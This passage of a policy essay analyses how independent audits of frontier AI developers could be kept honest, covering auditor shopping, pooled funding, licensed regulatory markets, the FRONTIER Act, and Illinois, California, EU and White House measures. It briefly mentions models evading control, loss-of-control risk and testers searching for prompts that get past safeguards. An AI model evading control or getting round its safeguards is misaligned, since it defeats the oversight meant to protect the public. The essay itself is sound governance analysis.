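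So few audits appeared that the law is a better test of a duty to publish than of private auditing. A requirement that Northway publish every audit of Heron would work only if someone could find out which audits took place. For instance, auditors could report each new contract to a public register, which would make a missing audit report easy to notice.

### Which remedies have evidence

Several groups have proposed ways to stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require large developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months of a law being enacted. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering the report's rigour and redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except to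 protect confidential information.

Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to certify that they are independent of developers. Anthropic also mentions pooled funding and cooling-off periods, during which a person who leaves an evaluator can't work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

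| Remedy | What it should prevent | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Choosing a lenient auditor | Strong, but only as part of Gujarat's package |
| Payment from a central pool | Dependence on the client | Strong, but only as part of Gujarat's package |
| Repeating some of the auditor's tests | False or careless reports | Strong as part of the package; tentative on its own |
| Rating auditors or paying for accuracy | Rewards for leniency | Suggestive, from Gujarat's second year |
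| An inspector of auditors | Low standards at audit firms | Moderate, from Lamoreaux's comparison |
| Publishing every result | Hiding bad results | No direct test; New York City's law shows how employers can avoid publishing |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job | None in these studies |

The package with the best evidence also takes the most control away from developers. Anthropic firmly recommends that developers engage an evaluator, but says only that agencies "could" assign evaluators at random. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in letting developers choose their own evaluators, though it deserves credit for raising the problem. If a legislature adopted only the firm recommendation, Northway could still hire the most lenient evaluator that qualified.

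Anthropic's rating system differs from the one in Gujarat, where researchers scored auditors on how well their readings matched a second measurement. Anthropic's example of a criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, which an agency can judge immediately instead of waiting years for a disaster. But an evaluator could write a careful, well-argued report and still miss the monitor that Northway switched off. A good rating system would also use repeated tests and planted faults.

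Cooling-off periods address the temptation to go easy on a future employer, since developers want to hire the people who are best at testing AI models. They don't address an evaluator's wish to keep a client. When experts are scarce, a long ban on working for developers may also deter researchers from joining an auditor. Gujarat similarly tried to keep auditors and clients from getting too close by setting a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, but false reports were still common.

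Bolton and colleagues considered a 2008 agreement on published credit ratings between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies. It required companies to pay upfront for a rating, whatever the outcome. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but companies can still shop among honest agencies for the best rating. Preventing that requires automatic disclosure of every rating a company requests. An agency paid regardless of the outcome may also put less effort into accuracy, so someone might need to oversee its methods.

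Whoever repeats the tests must also be able to punish false reports. Suppose a lenient report on Heron would bring an auditor $1 million in future work from Northway. If repeated tests would catch a false report 20% of the time, the penalty must be more than $5 million to make a false report unprofitable. A small auditor might not have $5 million. The threat of losing its licence would be enough only if the licence were worth more than $5 million in future profits. Assigning auditors at random would make false reports much easier to deter, because Northway could no longer promise the auditor more work.

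### Does a pool bring back central choice?

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the most detailed proposal for pooled funding in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading AI company would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. They estimate this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and no assessor could work on the same company indefinitely.

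Even $10 million would pay for about 22 level 1 audits, so the shortage of qualified auditors would be a bigger constraint than money.

One objection to having a fund or agency select auditors is that it brings back much of the central choice that private auditing was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide which auditors qualify, which methods count and how much work each firm gets. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to keep a list of approved evaluation methods that can change over time. An auditor with an unusual method would have to persuade the fund to approve it before showing that it works. Auditors might all adopt the fund's preferred tests and miss the same dangers.

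Random assignment also weakens the reward for doing better work. If five auditors qualify and each gets a fifth of the audits, the best earns no more than the worst. The fund could give better auditors more work, but it would have to know which ones are better. A purely random draw could also send a biology specialist to examine Heron's hacking ability, so the fund would at least have to draw from auditors with the right skills.

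This objection is serious, but a pool could still be better than a single regulator. The centre in Gujarat didn't have to know how each plant worked. It gave auditors work in proportion to their capacity, had others repeat a fifth of the readings, and paid bonuses by a formula. An AI fund could do something similar for tests that a second team can repeat. But it would need much more expertise to judge whether an auditor was right to reject a developer's argument about the risks of automated research.

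Private auditors must compete to please whoever chooses them. Letting a fund choose instead of Northway is therefore an improvement only if the fund wants accurate audits more than Northway does.

How independent a pooled fund makes auditors depends on who controls it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, convene the founding members and provide the first money. Auditors paid from a pool don't depend on any one developer, but they still depend on developers as a group. If developers could cut their contributions after harsh audits, the fund's managers would have a reason to choose gentler auditors, so contributions fixed by law would be safer.

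Anthropic also proposes that the government build its own ability to evaluate models, which might eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. Developers couldn't choose among government evaluators as they can among private ones, but if the government's became the only evaluator, there would be no other to compare it with.

A compromise is to let Northway choose one auditor and have the fund assign a second, with both reports published. Northway could pick a firm that understands its systems, and an auditor with a new method could win clients without the fund's approval. Comparing the two auditors' scores would also reveal leniency. Suppose the auditors that developers chose gave scores 4 points too high. One pair of audits couldn't show this, because the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Over 13 pairs, the average gap would have a typical error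 of 2 points, so a difference of 4 would be hard to explain by chance.

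## Private auditors licensed by the government

Evidence that an auditor scores its clients too high is useful only if somebody can act on it. A government that licenses auditors can act by revoking the auditor's licence. Clark and Hadfield proposed such a system for AI in 2019, and the FRONTIER Act would create one for the largest American developers.

### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield called their original design "global regulatory markets" and published the latest revision in 2026. The government sets the outcome, and companies must buy regulation from a licensed private regulator of their choice, which they can later switch. These regulators are auditors that can also impose requirements and collect fines, under their contract with the company and their authorization from the government.

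The 2026 revision applies the design to biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license firms that test models for this risk, and set a deadline for developers to have a contract with one. A group of experts would judge the applicants against a general principle, roughly that a firm's testing must justify high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use a model to help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence". They would review the licensed firms' work, often at first, and might add numerical requirements as they learned more.

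One firm might meet the principle by paying biologists to attack the model by hand, while another might train a second model to search for prompts that get past the safeguards.

A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In Hadfield and Clark's example, seven firms regulate facial recognition. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. A country that distrusts juries could license only the first six, while a country that distrusts data checks could license only the last four. A company that hired one of the statistical testers could sell in both countries, although each country might set its own targets. A world market could support more competing regulators than a national one.

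Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019, and the original paper suggested that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up in this market. Researchers who understood the technology would leave the developers and sell them regulatory services.

### Competing on cost

In this design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety. Every licensed regulator has to achieve the outcome the government has set, so a company that shops around should find a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

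Licensing private auditors works only if the government notices when one falls short. Hadfield and Clark suggest tracking the accident rates of each auditor's clients, checking random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, and trying to break into drones that an auditor has approved. The government would also have to keep several auditors in business, for instance by limiting their market shares, because it can't credibly threaten to close the only one. Hadfield and Clark expect auditors to help by exposing rivals that cheat, and say that watching five or ten auditors may be easier than watching a thousand companies.

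The checks are much more convincing for car accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose the government allows one injury accident per million miles, and a firm's clients drive 100 million miles a year. Clients that just met the limit would have about 100 accidents, typically give or take 10, so a firm whose clients had 150 would stand out within a year. A firm that tests models for help with biological weapons will probably see no attacks by users of those models in a given year, whether its tests are good or useless. The government then has to judge the firm's methods, as the expert group would. If the experts can't tell whether a cheap test is also a bad one, firms can compete on cost by lowering the quality of their tests.

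Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the American government did not formally oversee credit rating agencies, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems, and the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments would still need technical experts of their own, even though licensing private auditors is partly a response to the shortage of such experts.

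They also doubt that a market can work if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. Each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them to a rival. This is a serious limitation for the most advanced models, where the case for outside scrutiny is strongest.

### What to reward regulators for

Licensing can keep bad auditors out, but it doesn't by itself make the licensed ones invest in better tests. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study which government payments would encourage that investment.

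In one model, companies race to bring a powerful AI system to market. A company that skips safety work is faster and usually beats a careful rival, but it may cause a disaster. Companies gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

Suppose that skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and that the prize is very large compared with the cost of that work. We can calculate from the model's payoffs that society is better off when companies do the safety work if the chance of a disaster is above about 33%. Without regulation, companies would tend to skip it unless the chance was above about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the "dilemma zone".

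A high-quality regulator pays for good tests and catches some unsafe companies, while a low-quality one saves the money and catches none. If the chance of a disaster is 50% and a company has to stop when caught, catching slightly more than a third of unsafe companies is enough to make carefulness the more likely outcome.

In the model, paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches does not sustain good tests. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. If the regulator is good enough, they behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then has no reason to keep paying for good tests, and once it stops, the companies behave unsafely again.

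Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table shows a simplified version in which good tests cost the regulator 1 unit and the vigilant payment is 4. In the last row, the government usually fails to notice what the regulator missed.

| Payment rule | Regulator's profit with good tests | Regulator's profit without them |
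|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment; government discovers every miss | 3 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment; government discovers 10% of misses | 3 | 3.6 |

If the payment is 4 times the cost of good tests, the government must discover more than a quarter of the misses to make the tests worthwhile. If it discovers only 5%, the payment must be more than 20 times the cost. Bova and colleagues similarly stress that vigilant incentives require a government that can monitor the market well.

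They find that when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. They also advise against very generous payments unless the possible harm to outsiders is large, because such payments can slow companies down when the risk is low.

The condition that companies can see their regulator's effort is plausible for AI, since a developer's staff would deal with the auditor for months. But companies in the model can respond to a strict regulator only by behaving more safely or accepting the risk of getting caught. They can't switch to a lenient one, so the model doesn't test the danger of auditor shopping. It also has 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than the market for auditing the most advanced AI systems is likely to have.

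### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, would turn part of this design into law. One of its sponsors was reportedly still reworking it in November.

The bill concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

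Developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold face one or two kinds of audit, depending on their size.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and AI spending over three years | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Who audits | A competent third party, which needs no licence | The same, plus a licensed auditor (IVO) |
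| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's other precautions good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit could confirm that Northway keeps its promises without showing whether those promises are adequate, although federal rules would set minimum requirements for the framework. The licensed auditor has the harder job of judging the precautions themselves, including those for models that only Northway's staff use.

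To get a licence, an auditor would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry. Its plan would have to describe its tests, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would check that developers make them. The plan would also have to list its staff's qualifications and name any subcontractors. The department could set up expert panels on particular risks to advise it on granting and revoking licences, rather like Hadfield and Clark's expert group.

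### From the audit to an emergency order

Suppose Northway now counts as a very large developer. Under the bill, its audit would proceed as follows:

1. Northway hires a licensed auditor. The deadline is one year after the department first licenses an auditor with room for a client, or 90 days after Northway becomes a very large developer, whichever is later.
2. Northway gives the auditor prompt access to the unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. Northway can set narrow confidentiality and security rules, but the auditor must report any material limits on its access.
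3. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the department and to Northway at the same time. It lists weaknesses and the corrections Northway needs to make.
4. Northway has 14 days to tell the auditor what it has done or will do. The auditor then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Northway sends the department a summary of the findings with the auditor's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

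Sending the report to both at once improves on the credit ratings that companies could see before deciding whether to pay for or discard them. Northway can't suppress a bad report from an auditor it has hired. The auditor also can't wait for the next report if the facts change. If it learned in April that Northway had switched off a monitor, and concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report.

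If the auditor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, the auditor cannot itself fine Northway or stop the model.

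For lesser breaches, such as refusing access or missing a report, the fine is up to $1 million a day. But the section doesn't list failing to make the auditor's recommended corrections as a punishable breach. Northway could reply on time that it plans to make only half of them, and the auditor could tell the department that this is inadequate. It is unclear what would happen next if the danger were unacceptable but not imminent. The department could make corrections compulsory in some circumstances by writing rules, and it would be wise to do so.

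### How an auditor loses its licence

The department would have to revoke a licence if the auditor's plan was misleading, if the auditor lost its independence or failed to carry out its duties, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard. In the last case, the auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

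This resembles the vigilant incentive, except that the reward is the future profit from the licence rather than a government payment. An auditor keeps its income unless the government finds that it missed something. As in the model, the threat of losing that income is weak if the government rarely checks.

The rule could also encourage defensive reports. An auditor that listed 200 weaknesses in Heron could more easily claim to have warned about the one that mattered than an auditor that listed only the five most serious. Northway might then struggle to tell which corrections were urgent. There is no matching ground for revoking the licence of an auditor that wrongly condemns a safe model, though such an auditor would probably lose clients.

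Developers would choose and pay their own licensed auditors. Section 5 of the bill, which covers these auditors, does not provide for random assignment, a central pool or compulsory rotation, and it has no rule about fees. The section on yearly audits, by contrast, forbids developers to make payment depend on the result and forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. For licensed auditors, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to the department's rules, which must at least require auditors to disclose their sources of funding. An auditor that disclosed getting half its income from one developer would still depend on that income.

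The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report every year on how many auditors have licences, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the AI industry. These reports would give Congress some warning if the licensing system went wrong.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The licensed auditor judges whether Northway has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

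This is an outcome standard, but it contains no number. Suppose Heron brings Northway $2 billion a year in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If we compare only expected values, Heron passes as long as the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 2%. But nobody can measure that chance directly, and the definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. Four competent auditors could therefore reason as follows.

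| Auditor | Benefits counted | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Weighted harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | 1% | $1 billion | Pass |
| B | $2 billion | 4% | $4 billion | Fail |
| C | $8 billion, including customers' savings | 4% | $4 billion | Pass |
| D | $8 billion, including customers' savings | 4% | $12 billion, because it gives catastrophes triple weight | Fail |

Better evidence about Heron might settle the disagreement between A and B, but it would not settle the others. B and C disagree about which benefits matter, and C and D disagree about how much extra weight a disaster deserves because it is hard to reverse. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make these value judgements.

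The standard also allows more useful models to pose more risk. If Heron's benefits doubled, the maximum risk at which it could pass would also double, even though the people who might die in a catastrophe might not be the people who benefit.

Another weakness is that the standard compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose Heron's benefits are $8 billion and its expected harm is $4 billion, and a safeguard costing $50 million would cut that harm by $500 million. The safeguard is worth buying, but Heron passes without it. The auditor only has to recommend corrections needed to meet the standard, so it could leave this one out. A better standard would also require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

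There are good reasons to avoid a single figure. Nobody knows how to check compliance with a rule that the yearly chance of a catastrophe must be below 0.1%. Weighing benefits also takes into account the harm of blocking a useful model, such as one that would have helped to find new medicines. Without rules on which benefits count and how to treat uncertain estimates, the auditor's method would largely determine which models pass. The department could set such rules to narrow the differences between auditors, since it sets minimum requirements for their assessments and approves their plans.

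### When auditors disagree

The department could license both A and B. It has to find each plan adequate, but the bill doesn't require different plans to produce the same result for the same model.

No one might ever notice their disagreement, because a developer needs only one licensed auditor. If Northway hires A and a rival with an equally dangerous model hires B, Heron passes and the rival's model fails. The rival then has good reason to switch to A. Both auditors may be honest, but the one whose method is more favourable to developers would get more business.

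The bill has no procedure for settling opposite verdicts from two auditors. The closest provision lets the department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an auditor's findings. Suppose the department asks B to check A's approval of Heron, and B concludes that Heron fails. If B is right, A has verified a model that doesn't meet the standard and may have to lose its licence. A would reply that it followed a plan the department had approved. The department would have to decide who was right, and for that it would need its own view of Heron's risks.

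One auditor's finding of an imminent catastrophic risk is enough to require a referral, even if another auditor disagrees. The Secretary then makes the decision.

The department could look for disagreements before they cause trouble, for example by having every licensed auditor assess the same model once a year and comparing the results. If auditor A passed the model and the other four failed it, officials would know whose method to examine first. This would take up auditors' time, which is scarce, but that would be better than discovering the difference after a disaster.

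### Supporters and critics

Fathom, which promotes private governance, concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification. A developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants to convince somebody, such as a customer or an insurer, so it has a reason to choose an auditor they trust, but one that is required to have an audit may only want to pass. The FRONTIER Act makes verification mandatory for very large developers but still lets them choose their auditors, so it loses much of the advantage of voluntary verification.

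OpenAI also favours letting developers hire their own auditors. An auditor that works with a company for years learns its systems, and a developer may share secrets more readily with a firm it has chosen. But OpenAI would be one of the clients, and auditors chosen by their clients can have reason to report favourably. Under Gujarat's old rules, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often underreported pollution.

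Some industry critics object to the burden of audits. The fees should be small relative to these companies' AI spending. A very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so even a $5 million yearly audit would take only 0.15% of that. At the bottom of the "large" category, a $1 million yearly audit would take about 0.3%. The deadlines are more demanding, since fourteen days is not long to plan changes to a company's security or monitoring. Engineers who answer auditors' questions also have less time to fix the problems.

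Other critics fear that developers will capture the auditors, or that too few firms will qualify. Each problem makes the other worse. If six developers need a licensed auditor and only three firms have a licence, each firm would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. The department might also hesitate to revoke a licence if the other two firms could not take more clients. The shortage could be worse at the start, because the one-year deadline applies to all existing very large developers as soon as one licensed auditor has room for one client.

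Auditors who are both independent of the industry and expert in its technology are also hard to find. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. If the department interpreted independence very strictly, it might exclude the start-ups that Clark and Hadfield hoped would supply the market, but a loose interpretation could let a developer's former safety team audit its old colleagues. It might help a little if licensed auditors could hire specialists for part of an assessment, but the specialists would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest.

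The bill would restrict state rules on auditing AI developers without the delay it allows for its own licensed audits. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an auditor. Even if the department granted that licence on the day it finished the rules, the first licensed audit might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law.

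## What laws and pledges already ask of outside auditors

Several laws and pledges on outside auditing are further along than the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. The strictest is Illinois's SB 315, which requires developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) requires AI auditors to register with the same agency and sets rules for their conduct. Connecticut has so far chosen a voluntary pilot programme and Virginia a study, neither of which requires developers to have an audit.

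Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of models with systemic risk to bring in outside evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet duties that are legally binding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page pledge, the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies.

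| | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the test | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who sees the report | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, and the developer in its own framework | The auditor, within accepted auditing practice | The developer | The developer and two state bodies; the public gets a summary | Recommendations to the developer; the state can learn of the breach |
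| California SB 813 | The state for auditors; nobody for AI systems | The auditor | Any developer that wants an audit | Whoever the contract allows | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | State law, and industry standards where they exist | The auditor | The company under audit | That company | Suggested corrections |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within its duties under the AI Act | The evaluator and the developer | The developer | The developer and the EU's AI Office | The developer must weigh the result; the Commission can enforce the Act |
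| White House accord | The signatories, who plan to agree on standards | The auditor and the company | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody outside the company | The evaluator, within its access | The company picks; METR takes no payment | The company; the public too, if the terms allow | Bad publicity |

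### Keeping promises and being safe

An auditor can check whether a developer does what it promised, or judge whether its system is safe enough. An Illinois law requires the first kind of audit. A July 2026 analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly's privacy committee describes the law as the Illinois legislature passed it. Under that version, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls.

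Suppose Northway promises in its framework to monitor Heron's sessions and to test its hacking on the forty networks before release. If the auditor found the monitor switched off, the auditor would have to report this as a deviation and give the reason. Heron broke into only 3 networks because its budget was small, but the auditor might find nothing wrong with the hacking test, because Northway ran it and never promised a larger budget.

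This kind of audit can also reward a company for promising less. If Northway makes 50 specific promises and has a 98% chance of keeping each, it has a 36% chance of keeping them all. With 10 promises, the chance is 82%. Illinois limits the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. It also requires only substantial compliance, which allows for small lapses. Neither rule stops a developer from covering every subject with vague commitments.

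| Measure | Main question for the auditor | Must a developer have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | Yes, from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Are the controls needed to comply with state law in place? | No; the law binds auditors |
| White House accord | Do the company's controls work as intended? | No, but six companies have promised one |
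| EU code of practice | What do tests of the model show about systemic risks? | Signatories must have outside tests, with exceptions |
| California SB 813 | What risks does the system pose? | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Do the company's claims about risk and safeguards hold up? | No, but two companies have volunteered |

The EU code, SB 813 and the embedded evaluators come closer to addressing safety, because the auditor examines the danger as well as the paperwork. An evaluator under the EU code could test Heron with a larger budget and report the 6 break-ins. But Northway would still decide whether that level of risk was acceptable, subject to the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

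The EU code also lets a developer go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few capable auditors, developers could use the second exception often.

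None of these measures requires an auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed even stricter rules in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Three months later, Amodei signed the White House accord, which attaches no consequence to a failed audit. A company can sign a weak pledge and still argue for a strong law without contradicting itself, so the accord is a poor guide to what its signatories think is necessary.

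### How California's bill lost its safety standard

SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that many descriptions of it are out of date. CalMatters publishes the official summary of each version. In an early one, California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

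The next version dropped this presumption and put a new state commission in charge of designating auditors. By June 2026 the bill gave the commission seven members and required it to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" to recognize systems that went well beyond it. A system would have met the advanced standard only if its risk was appropriate given its purpose, its likely misuse and the severity of the possible harm. This was close to Hadfield and Clark's design.

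The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity all at once. This objection has some force if the commission tries to write every standard itself, but less if it relies on specialists. The Assembly committee suggested letting working groups draft the standards.

The final law keeps the working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but drops the commission, both sets of standards and the liability presumption. The bill passed, contrary to claims that it failed, and the state Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

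That text, reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical skill and is independent of the companies it examines. The applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also publish procedures for suspending an auditor, for example over misleading reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

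California will judge whether an auditor is competent but won't decide how safe a system has to be. Two designated auditors could apply different limits to Heron, reach opposite conclusions, and both keep their designation. Northway doesn't have to hire either of them, because the law expressly leaves that choice to developers. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If somebody sues Northway, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

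The Assembly committee lists several earlier California bills that at some stage would have required developers to hire independent auditors. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required yearly audits, with the results going to the Attorney General, but the final law doesn't. A bill on companion chatbots also lost its audit clause before it passed. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems.

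In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no settled procedures and no system for disciplining bad auditors. They had a point, but firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire one. California has now started with rules for the auditors, which answers part of the objection. Registered auditors may still have few clients until a law requires audits or customers demand them.

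### What counts as independent

The developer chooses its auditor under all of these measures. None uses random assignment or a central pool of money, both part of the successful package in Gujarat. They rely mostly on conflict-of-interest rules, and California's are the most detailed.

SB 813 lets developers pay auditors at market rates, but the terms can't depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work or to take a client if another financial or business relationship would impair their judgement. Anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. Nobody taking part in an audit can negotiate for a job with the client.

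An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor could finish examining Northway and apply for a job there days later. Brundage and colleagues wanted a waiting period in both directions. California left out the one that best protects against auditors being lenient because they hope the client will hire them.

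Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead of AB 1405's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This makes it easy for accounting firms to enter the market. These firms have long experience checking whether a company's controls work, but that doesn't by itself qualify them to find new ways past Heron's safeguards.

AB 1405 probably doesn't apply to a firm that only tests what a model can do. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a count of Heron's break-ins isn't such an audit. Some of the most important work on frontier models could therefore remain outside the registry.

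In Illinois, the auditor has to name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them. The White House accord commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but it doesn't define "independent" or include rules like those in Illinois. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

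Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* on 6 November that two companies could keep the same promise under the accord with audits of vastly different quality. A developer might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial.

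Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if developers had to use accredited firms. Her account of the gap is still correct, and the National Law Review makes the same criticism. Her remedy needs more caution, because accreditation works best when a profession already agrees on how to do the job, and there is no agreed way yet to audit a frontier model. A strict requirement could favour established firms over a small group such as METR, which may know much more about the models. Desai thinks good audits need both technical evaluators and people trained in assurance.

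### Who reads the findings

When Illinois requires an audit, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the auditor's report. The public gets only a summary of the findings. The developer publishes that summary, so it has some control over how bad the findings look.

Under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the company that hired it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must include the evidence for its conclusions, suggested corrections where appropriate, and a list of anything the auditor couldn't examine. If Northway refused to hand over the monitor's logs, for example, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But a clinic that wanted to buy Heron would see the disclosure only if Northway chose to share it.

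Secrecy also makes lenient auditors hard to catch. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. But a company that got an undeserved pass won't complain, and outsiders haven't read the report. That leaves the auditor's own staff, so AB 1405's protection for employees who report violations may turn out to be one of its most valuable provisions. The registry lists auditors but not their audits, so, as with New York City's hiring law, outsiders can't tell when a report is missing.

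SB 813 requires each IVO to report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its funding sources and changes to its governance or application. An earlier version would have required the report to cover how well existing tests and safeguards dealt with the risks auditors had observed. Under the current version, legislators may not learn what IVOs have found.

The accord sends findings to a committee of independent directors, who are supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. This could help when managers want to release a model on schedule and the auditor has found a serious fault. But the accord doesn't require publication, and the National Law Review points out that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they passed. Under the EU code, the developer sends the AI Office its own report on the model, along with any available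 reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why it had no outside evaluator.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most generous to the public in one respect, since it lets METR publish without approval. But no law would require Anthropic to renew it.

### What has started

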